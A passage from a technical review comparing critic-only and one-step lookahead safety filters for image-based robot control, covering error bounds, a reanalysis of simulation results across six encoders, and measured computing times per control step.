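### The bound for sums of rewards

Planning methods that maximise reward also combine a learned model with a critic, and their theory is more favourable to lookahead. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, studied a planner that searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward over H steps plus a critic's estimate of the rest. They bound how much total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy:

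loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [ C + e_p/2 + γ^H e_v ]

C = R_max e_m × (the sum of t γ^t for t = 0 to H − 1) + γ^H H e_m V_max

Here e_v is the largest critic error, e_m the one-step model error, and e_p the loss from an imperfect search. R_max and V_max are the largest possible reward and critic value. When H = 1 and e_m = e_p = 0, the policy uses the critic for a single step with an exact model and loses at most 2γe_v/(1 − γ).

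For γ = 0.99, the factor on the critic error is 198 at H = 1, 39 at H = 5 and 12 at H = 15, so looking ahead five steps instead of one cuts the critic's contribution to the bound about fivefold. If V_max takes its natural value of R_max/(1 − γ), the terms in H cancel, and the model's contribution is 2γ e_m R_max/(1 − γ)² at every horizon, including H = 1.

The safety filter gets neither benefit, for two reasons. First, the γ^H in the reward bound is the same modest factor as before, and most of the fivefold gain comes from 1/(1 − γ^H). That term appears because Sikchi and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the planner carries out all H actions before it plans again, so it uses the critic only once every H steps. A safety filter checks every action. Second, a single wrong acceptance can be enough for a failure, whereas a reward planner can make up for a poor step later.

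The two bounds also measure model error differently. Sikchi and colleagues use total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and under the real system. These differences add up linearly over the steps, without a growth factor. But if both the system and the model are deterministic, the distance is 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, however small the error. The bound would therefore be uninformative for a world model such as DINO-WM, which predicts a single next latent state.

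The trade-off seems to work in practice for rewards. Sikchi and colleagues added lookahead to two existing methods that learn a critic from recorded data, and average scores on standard robot-simulation datasets rose by 16% and 29%. But their planner searches over many action sequences, so part of the gain may come from finding better actions rather than from judging a given action more accurately.

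### What the existing guarantees assume

Sue and colleagues prove that a critic-only filter with the exact optimal critic and a threshold of zero never lets the system leave the safe set. Each step outside the failure set gives a reward between 0 and 1, and entering the failure set at step t incurs a penalty of 1/(γ^t (1 − γ)). Discounted to the start of the episode, this penalty always equals 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the sum of the discounted rewards collected before it. Any action that leads to a state from which failure is unavoidable therefore has a negative score, and the filter blocks it unless it is the best action available. The best action has a negative score only if the system is already outside the safe set.

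The printed proof treats the immediate reward for a step into a doomed state as negative, but by the paper's definition the reward is negative only if the step enters the failure set itself. The sum above corrects this error, and the theorem still holds.

The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, exact maximisation over actions and episodes of finite length. If failure is unavoidable from a state but would occur only after the episode ends, the state never incurs the penalty, so it looks safe. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for a suboptimal critic, and they recommend raising the threshold until the filter is safe in practice.

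A higher threshold protects against accepting unsafe actions. If the critic error is at most 0.05 everywhere, a threshold of 0.05 ensures that every accepted action has an exact score of at least zero. A higher threshold doesn't protect against a bad fallback action, because the action with the highest learned score can be worse than the best one by up to twice the critic error, here 0.1. If the fallback policy stays in control for several steps, it can lose that much at each step, and the system may drift into the unsafe set even though the filter applies its learned scores correctly. The lookahead filter has the same weakness, since it uses the same fallback policy.

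Lookahead has a guarantee that tolerates model error. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, start from a barrier function h on the latent state, which is non-negative in the region to protect. A controller that works in the latent space must satisfy h(ẑ′) ≥ α h(z), where α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. (Their paper writes the rate as 1 − α.) This is the same type of condition as in the smooth filter of Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues. If h has Lipschitz constant L and the model error is never larger than d, the real next state satisfies

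h(z′) ≥ α h(z) − L d

As a result, h can fall below zero, but if it starts above −L d/(1 − α), it stays above that level, because multiplying the level by α and subtracting L d gives the same level. The system is safe if no failure has a latent state with h between this level and zero, so the designer has to leave a safety margin of L d/(1 − α). With L = 3 and d = 0.02, the margin is 0.06 for α = 0 and 0.4 for α = 0.85. With L = 20 and α = 0.85, it is 2.7, more than the whole range of a margin function between −1 and 1. A filter with a larger α slows the robot more gradually but needs a larger margin, because past errors take longer to fade.

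Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate the result with two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The latent state contains only their relative position and the controlled car's heading, and an unmodelled disturbance of strength 1 pushes the cars together. The continuous-time version of the theorem, with a rate of 2, requires an extra 1/2 unit of distance, so they set the barrier at 5 units. The nominal controller steers toward the other car's starting position and would bring the cars too close on its own. With the filter, the car reached its goal and kept the minimum distance.

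In a second experiment, on balancing a pole on a cart, Lutkus and colleagues applied the matching theorem for stability with a learned two-dimensional latent state. Multiplying the Lipschitz constant by the model error gave a bound of 3.13, while direct computation along simulated trajectories gave 1.93, which shows how loose such bounds can be. They estimated the inputs to the bound on a grid and did not formally verify them, so this example, too, illustrates the method without certifying the system.

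The theorem needs a worst-case limit on the model error over the whole relevant region, but held-out data give only a sample of errors. It also needs a valid barrier function, and even an exact safety value is not one. The barrier condition requires h to rise again in the band just below zero, but states with negative V cannot recover. Subtracting a constant from V does not help, because the best action is only guaranteed not to lower V. A braking car, for example, keeps the same V until it stops. Model errors under the fallback policy can therefore add up, just as critic errors can.

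Finally, the theorem counts a latent state as unsafe if the encoder maps even one failure to it. An encoder that confuses many safe situations with failures may leave no region to protect. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work. Mootz and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on when an encoder that discards information still permits such a certificate.

Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee for rollouts of the nominal policy also covers learned models if the model error is small enough. Estimating the chance of staying safe for n steps to within a given tolerance requires the one-step total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics to be at most that tolerance divided by n, in every state. Their Atari settings use a tolerance of 0.09 and 30 steps, so the limit is 0.003. A learned model also requires four times as many samples for the same confidence, so their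 512 samples give only about 75% confidence.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, extend the result to continuous states. For the same tolerance and horizon, they require the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to be below 0.0000045 in every state. They call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. Training DreamerV3 reduces an upper bound on this divergence but does not guarantee that the divergence falls below any particular value.

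## A simulation comparison with the same critic and both decision rules

The bounds favor one filter or the other depending on quantities that are difficult to measure separately. It is easier to run both filters on the same task and count the failures, as Tabbara and colleagues did in simulation. For each pairing of a task with an image encoder, they trained one safety critic and one fallback policy, then ran the critic-only rule and the one-step lookahead rule with that same critic from the same starting states. The numbers below come from their preprint, posted on 18 September 2025.

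### Three tasks and six encoders

In the humanoid task, a simulated Unitree G1 robot picks up an apple and places it in a bowl. The robot fails if its hand touches the bowl. The filter receives images from a head-mounted camera and the positions and velocities of 25 joints. The nominal policy also receives the exact positions of the apple and the bowl. The simulator outputs only whether the hand is touching the bowl, so the team trained a classifier as the margin function.

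The Dubins car is a standard test problem in which a car moves at constant speed on a plane and can only steer. It has to reach a goal without hitting either of two obstacles. The filter takes overhead images as input, and a single image is enough because it shows the car's position and heading. The margin function is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

CarGoal comes from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. A small vehicle has to reach a goal in an arena with hazardous areas. The filter gets the view from the vehicle and 24 sensor readings. The nominal policy was trained to reach goals with no penalty for entering hazards, so it drives straight through them. Tabbara and colleagues also recorded data in the driving simulator CARLA, but used the data only to test failure classifiers, not filters.

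The six encoders differ in what they learned before the critic's training began:

- **DINO** joins the DINOv2 features of all image patches into one vector of about 75,000 numbers.
- **DINO-CLS** uses only DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image.
- **VC-1** learned to fill in hidden patches of robot and everyday images.
- **R3M** learned from first-person video of people's daily activities.
- **ResNet** is an older network that learned to classify photographs.
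- **WM-R** started from random weights and learned together with the transition function, on recordings of the task itself.

For each encoder and task, the team trained a DINO-WM-type transition function, which predicts the next latent state from the last three. They used 3,000 episodes for the humanoid and 2,000 for each of the other tasks, all recorded with the nominal controllers. Training on these recordings favours lookahead, which has to predict the effects of the nominal policy's actions. The advantage shrinks once the fallback policy has taken the robot to places the nominal policy rarely visits. The team trained the critic on transitions from the simulator rather than transitions predicted by the world model.

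Each filter ran for 50 episodes. Tabbara and colleagues report the share of episodes that reached the goal and the number of violations, meaning the average number of time steps per episode spent in the failure set. A hand that rests on the bowl for 20 steps counts as 20 violations, so readers cannot tell from the average how many episodes included a contact. In their 2026 paper on filters that take a safety rule in ordinary language, they instead report the share of episodes with a collision and how often the filter overrode the nominal policy, neither of which is in the 2025 results.

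### Both rules with frozen encoders

Freezing the encoder while the critic trains keeps it compatible with the transition function, so both rules can run. The table shows violations per episode, with the task success rate in parentheses.

| Encoder | Humanoid, critic-only | Humanoid, lookahead | Dubins car, critic-only | Dubins car, lookahead | CarGoal, critic-only | CarGoal, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
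| DINO-CLS | 1.28 (34%) | 3.64 (44%) | 4.96 (98%) | 5.68 (100%) | 48.62 (44%) | 68.82 (44%) |
| DINO | 3.52 (10%) | 1.86 (54%) | 9.80 (98%) | 9.44 (98%) | 57.70 (20%) | 35.16 (22%) |
| VC-1 | 4.76 (2%) | 4.62 (34%) | 8.92 (98%) | 8.68 (98%) | 53.48 (38%) | 77.36 (58%) |
| R3M | 1.88 (38%) | 8.14 (32%) | 8.44 (98%) | 8.18 (98%) | 73.42 (86%) | 35.60 (0%) |
| ResNet | 5.40 (32%) | 3.74 (50%) | 8.76 (98%) | 8.18 (98%) | 54.82 (42%) | 60.36 (98%) |
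| WM-R | 3.82 (18%) | 3.56 (54%) | 4.66 (98%) | 4.72 (98%) | 48.26 (32%) | 79.62 (42%) |
| Mean | 3.4 (22%) | 4.3 (45%) | 7.6 (98%) | 7.5 (98%) | 56 (44%) | 59 (44%) |
| No filter | 4.98 (36%) | | 8.18 (98%) | | 61.06 (100%) | |

Lookahead has fewer violations in 10 of the 18 pairs: four of six on the humanoid, four of six on the Dubins car and two of six in CarGoal. A fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 18 tosses about 41% of the time, so this count is not evidence that either rule is better. The means are also close. The largest relative gap is on the humanoid, and it depends on one encoder, R3M. Without R3M, the humanoid means are 3.8 for the critic-only filter and 3.5 for lookahead, which reverses their order.

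On the Dubins car, the encoder matters far more than the decision rule. For the same encoder, the two rules differ by at most 0.72 violations, while the critic-only results range from 4.66 to 9.80 across encoders. Predicting one step ahead does little to correct a critic that has learned the wrong unsafe set.

The clearest difference between the rules is in task success on the humanoid, where lookahead averages 45% and the critic-only filter 22%. Lookahead has the higher success rate with five of the six encoders. With 50 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The gaps for DINO (44 points), WM-R (36) and VC-1 (32) are much too large to be explained by the choice of episodes, though retraining might still change them. The critic may have scored the nominal policy's actions too low, causing the critic-only filter to refuse many safe ones. This would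 match the concern of Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues that a critic sees few such actions in training. The intervention rates would help test this explanation, but the 2025 paper doesn't report them.

Twelve of the 36 frozen-encoder filters, six under each rule, had more violations than the nominal policy alone. A filter can increase violations if its fallback policy steers badly, or if the filter takes over inside a hazard and the fallback policy needs more steps to get out than the nominal policy would have needed to drive across. On the Dubins car, the lookahead filters with R3M and ResNet had exactly the same violations and success rate as the nominal policy, most likely because they never rejected an action.

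The CarGoal results are hard to rank because a stricter filter tends to have both fewer violations and fewer successes. With R3M, lookahead halves the violations, but the vehicle doesn't reach the goal in any of the 50 episodes, compared with 86% of them under the critic-only rule. In three more of the six pairs (VC-1, ResNet and WM-R), the filter with fewer violations also succeeds less often. Each filter ran at a single threshold, whose value the paper omits, so one rule could look safer only because it was stricter at that threshold. Running each filter at several thresholds and comparing violations at equal success rates would show whether one rule is safer for the same task performance. The paper also gives no confidence intervals and no results from repeated training runs.

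### DINO and R3M on the humanoid task

Tabbara and colleagues base their advice about when to look ahead mainly on results from two encoders in the humanoid task. Lookahead cuts violations from 3.52 to 1.86 with DINO but raises them from 1.88 to 8.14 with R3M.

The paper attributes the difference to how well each encoder supports prediction. DINO's vector keeps the features of every patch, which helps the transition function predict where things will be, but the critic has trouble learning from such a large vector. R3M's compact vector is easy for the critic to use, but the transition function predicts it poorly. In terms of the error bounds, DINO would have a large critic error at the nominal action and a small model error, and R3M the reverse. The evidence about the models is a set of images reconstructed from the predicted latent states, and R3M's look worse than DINO's. The paper gives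 no numerical model error, and a blurry image need not mean an error in the parts of the latent state that matter for safety.

The R3M filter's interventions probably added violations, so accepting too many actions doesn't seem to be its only problem. It had 8.14 violations, whereas a filter that accepted every action would have had the nominal policy's 4.98. The same fallback policy produced only 1.88 violations when the critic-only rule decided when to use it, so the wrong predictions probably made the R3M filter switch at the wrong moments.

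A simulator allows a direct test of this explanation. The experimenter can run a copy of the simulation one step ahead with the nominal action, encode the resulting image and give that latent state to the critic in place of the predicted one. If the violations fall back to about 2, errors in the transition function caused the increase. If they stay near 8, the critic's scores for the next states are wrong. Tabbara and colleagues report no such test.

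The R3M gap is also less likely than the DINO gap to be due to chance. Over 50 episodes, the hand touched the bowl for 94 steps under the critic-only rule and 407 under lookahead. If a typical contact lasts 20 steps, the difference amounts to about 16 episodes. For DINO, the totals are 176 and 93 steps, a difference of about four episodes under the same assumption. The rise in DINO's success rate from 10% to 54% is stronger evidence for lookahead than the difference in contact steps.

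With DINO, lookahead also has fewer violations in the other two tasks, though only slightly fewer on the Dubins car. The R3M result does not hold in either task. The two rules perform almost equally on the Dubins car, and in CarGoal lookahead has fewer violations but never reaches the goal.

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that lookahead is probably better when an encoder suits a world model, and the critic is preferable otherwise. WM-R, an encoder trained together with the transition function, should be a good test of this rule. With WM-R, lookahead is slightly better on the humanoid (3.56 against 3.82 for the critic), level on the Dubins car, and much worse in CarGoal (79.62 against 48.26). This counts against the rule, although the paper doesn't report how accurate the WM-R model was. An encoder can also make its features easy to predict by leaving out details that are hard to predict,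 and a small hazard on the floor might be one of them.

DINO-CLS uses the same DINOv2 network as DINO, but on the humanoid it does better with the critic-only rule (1.28 against 3.64). A designer therefore can't choose the decision rule from the vision network alone, because how the filter uses the network's output can change which rule does better.

### Why fine-tuning the encoder invalidates the world model

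Tabbara and colleagues also trained a second set of critics while fine-tuning the encoder, so the safety loss adjusted both the encoder and the critic. The old transition function no longer fits the fine-tuned encoder, and even a simple change to the encoder makes the function's predictions inaccurate.

Suppose the latent state is a single number, the distance to a wall in metres, and the car travels 2 metres per step. The transition function has learned to subtract 2. Fine-tuning then doubles the scale, so a distance of 10 metres becomes a latent state of 20. The transition function subtracts 2 and predicts 18, which the new critic treats as 9 metres, but the car is 8 metres away. Each prediction overestimates the distance by a metre, even though the transition function was perfect for the old encoder and the critic is perfect for the new one. In a real latent state with thousands of numbers,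 fine-tuning can change the features in less regular ways, so rescaling the predictions may not correct them.

Retraining the transition function with the new encoder would solve the problem, but training one world model took one to two days on an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, and the team would have had to repeat this for every encoder and task. They did not retrain it, so the table shows the violations and success rates of the fine-tuned filters in critic-only mode. The last row, Scratch, is a vision network that started from random weights and learned only from the critic's loss.

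| Encoder | Humanoid | Dubins car | CarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-CLS | 0.42 (44%) | 0.60 (98%) | 30.68 (26%) |
| DINO | 4.62 (36%) | 2.58 (98%) | 35.78 (26%) |
| VC-1 | 1.74 (0%) | 7.26 (98%) | 19.40 (24%) |
| R3M | 0.44 (50%) | 7.90 (98%) | 48.52 (32%) |
| ResNet | 5.30 (32%) | 5.50 (98%) | 19.74 (20%) |
| WM-R | 8.10 (42%) | 4.50 (98%) | 35.70 (6%) |
| Mean of the six | 3.4 (34%) | 4.7 (98%) | 32 (22%) |
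| Scratch | 2.82 (2%) | 5.96 (98%) | 36.04 (28%) |

Compared with the frozen critic-only filters, fine-tuning reduces violations in 16 of 18 cases, all except DINO and WM-R on the humanoid. If fine-tuning had no effect, at least 16 reductions in 18 would occur less than once in a thousand trials, so this is the study's best-supported result, even allowing for the tasks and nominal policies that the cases share. The largest reduction is on the Dubins car with DINO-CLS, where violations drop from 4.96 to 0.60.

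The Dubins car has only three state variables, so a correct unsafe set is available for comparison. Tabbara and colleagues plotted the unsafe set that each critic had learned for one fixed heading. The set learned with frozen DINO features was less accurate than the one from the Scratch network. After fine-tuning, it was much more accurate, and violations fell from 9.80 to 2.58.

In CarGoal, fine-tuning cuts mean violations from 56 to 32, but it also lowers mean success from 44% to 22%, and five of the six filters reach the goal less often than before. The nominal policy always reaches the goal. Tabbara and colleagues describe these filters as overly conservative.

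A fine-tuned filter makes no predictions at run time, but it still starts from a world model. The encoder for the joint and sensor readings learned its features during world-model training, and fine-tuning only adjusts them. Tabbara and colleagues give this as a reason to train a world model even for a critic-only filter. They found that the world model predicted future readings poorly when they attached the raw readings directly to the image features. They don't report the same comparison for the filters, so this is evidence only about the world model's accuracy.

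### Fine-tuned critic-only filters against frozen lookahead filters

A designer who wants to train the world model only once can keep the encoder frozen and look ahead, or fine-tune the encoder and use the critic alone. Every filter in this study took less than 20 milliseconds per step, including the prediction, so computing time was not a deciding factor.

The fine-tuned critic-only filter has fewer violations than the frozen lookahead filter in 13 of 18 pairs. If the two filters were equally likely to come out ahead in each pair, the fine-tuned filter would lead in 13 or more about 5% of the time. It has fewer violations in all six pairs on the Dubins car, four of six in CarGoal and three of six on the humanoid. If the designer can try all six encoders and keep the one with the fewest violations, the fine-tuned filter does better on every task, with 0.42 violations against 1.86 on the humanoid,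 0.60 against 4.72 on the Dubins car and 19.40 against 35.16 in CarGoal.

In CarGoal, however, the filter with fewer violations has the lower success rate in all six pairs. With ResNet, for example, the fine-tuned filter has 19.74 violations and a 20% success rate, while the lookahead filter has 60.36 violations and a 98% success rate. The lookahead filter in this pair behaves almost like the unfiltered policy, while the fine-tuned filter stops nearly everything. The humanoid results have no such pattern. Fine-tuned R3M is better than its lookahead counterpart on both measures, with 0.44 violations and 50% success compared with 8.14 and 32%. Fine-tuned DINO is worse on both, with 4.62 violations and 36% success compared with 1.86 and 54%.

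Tabbara and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning the encoder and using the critic alone is generally better than looking ahead with a frozen encoder. Their table supports this overall, but two of their supporting statements don't match it. They write that the lookahead filters generally have substantially more violations in both CarGoal and the humanoid task, but on the humanoid each method has fewer violations in three pairs. They also write that lookahead slightly outperforms the fine-tuned critic on the Dubins car, but the fine-tuned critic has fewer violations there with all six encoders. The gap ranges from 4.50 against 4.72 with WM-R to 0.60 against 5.68 with DINO-CLS. Their statement would be correct for the critic-only filters with frozen encoders, which lookahead narrowly beats in four of six pairs, so they may have mixed up the two comparisons.

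The comparison also changes the encoder and the decision rule together. With frozen encoders, switching the rule makes little difference to mean violations, while fine-tuning the encoder under the same rule reduces them in 16 of 18 cases. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether lookahead would improve results with a fine-tuned encoder, because testing this requires a retrained transition function, which Tabbara and colleagues didn't train.

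Later papers describe two ways around the choice. *BarrierFormer* (2026) uses a transformer to predict future states and a barrier critic to check them, and it keeps training the transformer and its prediction output while the critic learns. Freezing the transformer and its prediction output after the first phase of training lowered performance. The paper attributes this to predictions that drifted from the simulator as the policy's actions moved away from the original data, and to frozen features that had been learned for prediction and imitation, not for safety. Because both parts were frozen at once, the experiment can't show how much each reason contributed. The second reason agrees with the gains from fine-tuning in the 2025 study.

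The other way is to freeze the encoder and train new layers on top of it. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) does this for a filter that works on several two-armed robots. It adds a small network that combines the output of a large pre-trained encoder with the speed of each robot link, followed by three blocks of attention layers that relate each link to its surroundings. The new layers can specialise in safety without changing the encoder's output, so a transition function trained on that output would remain valid. A lookahead filter could pass the function's predictions through the new layers before scoring them.

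## Measured computing time per control step

Both filters encode the camera images and call the critic, so only the prediction separates their computing times. For one proposed action, the time per step is roughly:

- critic-only filter: encoding + critic
- lookahead filter with horizon H: encoding + H × (transition function + fallback policy) + critic

These sums leave out the fallback call after a refusal and, for horizons above 1, the margin function.

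The encoder can take up nearly all the computing time in a control step. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai timed each part of their critic-only filter, which accepts a safety rule in ordinary language. Its encoder, which comes from the large robot control network π0.5, took about 42.4 ms per step. The critic took 0.44 ms and the fallback policy 0.41 ms, so encoding took 98% of the total. Adding a transition function as fast as the critic would hardly change that total, while adding one as slow as the encoder would almost double it.

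### Checking one action

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal timed four filters on the same Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics processor. The filters used a Dreamer-type world model and images from three cameras showing a robot arm with a dustpan. The lookahead filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy took 18.09 ms per step. UNISafe, which also treats unfamiliar latent states as unsafe, took 17.42 ms, and ACoFi took 17.17 ms.

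ACoFi provides the critic-only figure. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, define its rule as follows. The filter encodes the newest image, scores the proposed action with the critic and accepts it if

Q(z,a) > (1 − γ) l(z) + γ ε + q

The first two terms on the right cancel the offset that discounting adds to a critic-only score. The last term, q, is a safety allowance that the filter adjusts according to how much its recent scores were too high. The filter checks those scores by computing the margin and the safety value once the next real observation arrives, so it never predicts a future state to judge an action.

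If Cao and Bansal kept this rule in their version, looking one step ahead took 0.92 ms (about 5%) longer than using the critic alone. This difference may understate the time prediction takes, because ACoFi makes extra calls to the margin function and critic. Differences in the code could also account for a gap this small.

The difference in computing time is small partly because a critic-only filter built on a Dreamer-type model has to update the recurrent memory at every step anyway. A lookahead filter can make this update early, using the proposed action. If the robot carries out that action, the filter can reuse the result when it encodes the next image. It needs a second update only if it rejects the proposed action, because the robot then carries out a different one.

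Adding a worst-case search takes much more computing time. Cao and Bansal's filter predicts the next latent state and then searches the states around it for the lowest safety value. It took 39.59 ms per control step, 21.5 ms more than the plain lookahead filter. The search repeatedly computes the slope of V and changes the state to lower V. Each change depends on the previous one, so the processor cannot compute them in parallel.

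Tabbara and colleagues reported one total per encoder for their 2025 simulation study, covering encoding, prediction and the choice of a safe action:

| Encoder | Time per step | Size of all networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 8.9 ms | 275 MB |
| WM-R | 11.9 ms | 275 MB |
| DINO-CLS | 16.1 ms | 291 MB |
| R3M | 16.3 ms | 275 MB |
| VC-1 | 16.7 ms | 611 MB |
| DINO | 19.3 ms | 510 MB |

The critic-only mode was not timed separately, so these totals cannot show how long the prediction takes. The ResNet and R3M filters use the same type of vision network and the same amount of memory, yet their times differ by 7.4 ms, eight times the gap between ACoFi and the plain lookahead filter. Other parts of the program, such as image preparation, may explain the 7.4 ms difference.

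### Checking many candidate actions

Prediction takes a lot of computing time in the smooth filters, which compare many actions at every step. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues timed both rules for their robot arm on an Nvidia A6000 Ada with 48 GB of memory. The world model was a DINO-WM with 19 million parameters.

| Candidate actions | Lookahead | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.7 ms | 0.33 ms |
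| 30 | 114.6 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 50 | out of memory | 1.85 ms |
| 3,800 | out of memory | 3.96 ms |
| 7,600 | out of memory | 9.60 ms |

These times evidently exclude the encoder, since a vision network could not process two camera images in a third of a millisecond.

Going from 10 to 30 candidates added 73.9 ms, or 3.7 ms per candidate. If the trend is linear, a single candidate would take about 7 ms. Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the memory limit, because a designer could split the candidates into batches to fit them in memory, but 50 candidates would still take about 190 ms in two batches, and 7,600 would take about 28 seconds. The critic scored all 7,600 in under 10 ms.

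The size of the inputs explains most of this difference. The world model takes in 768 vectors, 256 patch vectors for each of three moments. A transformer applies most of its weights to every vector, so one prediction needs on the order of 15 billion multiplications. The critic receives only the average of the current 256 vectors and passes it through three layers of 512 units, which takes about one million multiplications.

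A critic-only filter can also be slow if it scores many actions inefficiently. When the language-conditioned filter of Tabbara, Yang and Sibai rejects an action, it chooses a replacement from 200 candidates, which raised its time per step from about 43 ms to about 220 ms. Two hundred critic calls and 100 policy calls, made one after another, would take about 130 ms, so the program probably did not process the candidates in parallel. Results from Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues suggest that one large batch would take a few milliseconds. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai propose sampling fewer candidates or training a network to output the nearest safe action directly. In their experiments the simulator waited for the filter, which a physical robot cannot do.

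### Longer horizons and larger models

Lengthening the horizon affects computing time differently from adding candidates, because the processor can evaluate many candidates at once but must finish each predicted step before starting the next. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both effects for a filter that helps a robot arm complete its task, not one that prevents failures. The filter monitors the arm's policy and, when the policy stops making progress, searches a learned world model for a better sequence of actions. On an RTX 5090, one rollout of 16 steps took 9.5 ms, or about 0.6 ms per step. A batch of 256 such rollouts took 44.2 ms, less than five times as long.

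Crosby and colleagues' world model has 29.6 million parameters, 50% more than the DINO-WM above. Yet the 4,096 predictions in the batch took about 0.01 ms each, compared with 3.7 ms for each additional DINO-WM prediction. The graphics processors differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 300-fold. The main reason is probably that Crosby and colleagues predict a compact state instead of hundreds of patch vectors. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the computing time of looking ahead, and the number of vectors per latent state is a better one.

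Models that generate whole video frames are even slower. Crosby and colleagues cite two systems that use such models to correct robot policies, one taking about 2 seconds per intervention and the other about 20, on different hardware.

Without images, even optimising a whole sequence of future actions takes little computation. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations for filters on three simulated systems with two to four state variables. A filter that used known equations of motion to solve an optimisation problem over several future steps needed 1.0 to 2.6 million operations per control step. A learned network that mapped the state and proposed action directly to a safe action needed about 85,000, which is 12 to 30 times fewer. Even the first filter needed thousands of times fewer operations than a single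 DINO-WM prediction.

The computing time of that optimisation also depends on the horizon, because the numbers of unknown actions and constraints both grow in proportion to it. Doubling the horizon therefore quadruples the size of the matrix that links them. The solver also needs more iterations in some states than in others, which makes its running time hard to predict. Yin and colleagues avoid this unpredictability with a learned filter that imitates the solver but always stops after a fixed number of iterations, typically ten. Their filter needed 21,000 to 60,000 operations.

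### When lookahead fits the control rate

The control rate limits the time available for each step. A robot has 66.7 ms between actions at 15 Hz, 50 ms at 20 Hz, and 20 ms at 50 Hz. The table lists the highest rate each filter could sustain on its own hardware, calculated from the measured times.

| Filter | Predicts at run time | Time per step | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabbara and colleagues, ResNet | yes | 8.9 ms | 112 Hz |
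| Huriot and colleagues (ACoFi) | no | 17.2 ms | 58 Hz |
| Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy | yes | 18.1 ms | 55 Hz |
| Tabbara and colleagues, DINO | yes | 19.3 ms | 52 Hz |
| *When World Models Lie*, worst-case search | yes | 39.6 ms | 25 Hz |
| Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, one action | no | 43.3 ms | 23 Hz |
| Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 200 candidates | no | about 220 ms | 4.5 Hz |

The slowest filter that checks a single action makes no prediction. Its large encoder takes more than twice as long as an entire step of the plain lookahead filter.

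At 15 Hz, one-step lookahead for a single action leaves about 48 ms of each control step unused. A DINO-WM filter could use that time to check about a dozen more actions at 3.7 ms each, far fewer than the 7,600 that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues sample for their arm. A compact model like that of Crosby and colleagues could run a batch of 256 rollouts of 16 steps in the same time.

The filters of Tabbara and colleagues just fit within the 20 ms control step at 50 Hz. The DINO version leaves 0.7 ms, which is not enough for a second DINO-WM prediction. The team concludes that the filters suit real-time use at 50 Hz and that their networks fit in the storage of most edge devices (small computers on board a robot). However, fitting in storage does not show that the networks run fast enough on those devices, and a slower processor could easily push the DINO version past 20 ms.

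These totals also leave out the nominal policy, which may need the same processor. In the hardware trials of Crosby and colleagues, one call to the arm's policy took 180 ms and one full search for a correction took 108 ms. The arm carried out four actions after each search, so the two together averaged 72 ms per action, or 13.9 Hz. With the same 30-second limit per trial, the arm carried out 20% fewer actions with the filter than without it.

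Spreading the work over several actions is riskier for a safety filter, because the robot carries out the later actions without checking them against a new image. Even a filter that keeps up with the control rate acts on a slightly old image. A car at 80 km/h travels 0.4 metres in 18 ms, 0.9 metres in 40 ms and 4.9 metres in 220 ms. If the margin is the distance to a wall, the designer has to raise the threshold by at least the distance travelled during the delay.

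### Training time and memory

A filter that runs quickly may still take days to train. In the 2025 study by Tabbara and colleagues, each world model took one to two days to train on an RTX 5090, and each critic took another one to two days, so one lookahead filter took two to four days. The whole comparison used 18 world models and 39 critics for the three tasks in which the filters ran, which comes to roughly 57 to 114 days of GPU time.

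Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues trained the world model for their robot arm in about 12 hours, on 735 recorded trajectories. They computed the image features once in advance, which works only with a frozen encoder, so the vision network did not have to run during training. Their critic learned from trajectories imagined by the world model, so the critic-only filter needs those predictions computed during training and not on the robot.

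Skipping the world model does not always make training faster. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained their language-conditioned filter on simulator transitions without one, and each filter took three to five days on an Nvidia H100. Limited memory also restricted the critic's input to the average of the encoder's 968 output vectors, which takes 8 KB per transition. A critic that learned how to combine the vectors would need all of them, or about 7.6 MB per transition. For the 100,000 transitions in their training store, that would raise the memory from 0.8 GB to about 740 GB.

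## Experiments on errors in the safety critic

A critic-only filter can score thousands of actions in one control step, but its decisions are only as accurate as those scores. Experiments have traced bad scores to the critic's training actions and to the shape of its margin function. Other experiments show that even a usable critic may need a threshold far from zero. Looking one step ahead can reduce errors when the training data lack the nominal policy's actions. It does not fix problems with the margin function or the threshold, because a lookahead filter depends on both in the same way.

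### Training data from the fallback policy

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues point out that the critic usually learns from the fallback policy's actions, which may never include grasping the bag of sweets. The critic then has little data on what happens when the arm drags the bag along the table, as the nominal policy might. This gap is tolerable in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the critic only to improve a policy, and many methods deliberately lower uncertain scores. But a safety filter will refuse safe actions if their scores are too low.

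Their remedy is to let the nominal policy generate half of the training data. Each imagined trajectory starts from a recorded observation and lasts at most eight steps. Either the nominal policy or the fallback policy chooses the actions, with equal probability. The paper gives the name LatentCBF to the smooth filter that uses this critic and a smoother margin function. (CBF stands for control barrier function, the theory behind the condition Q(z,a) − ε ≥ α(V(z) − ε).)

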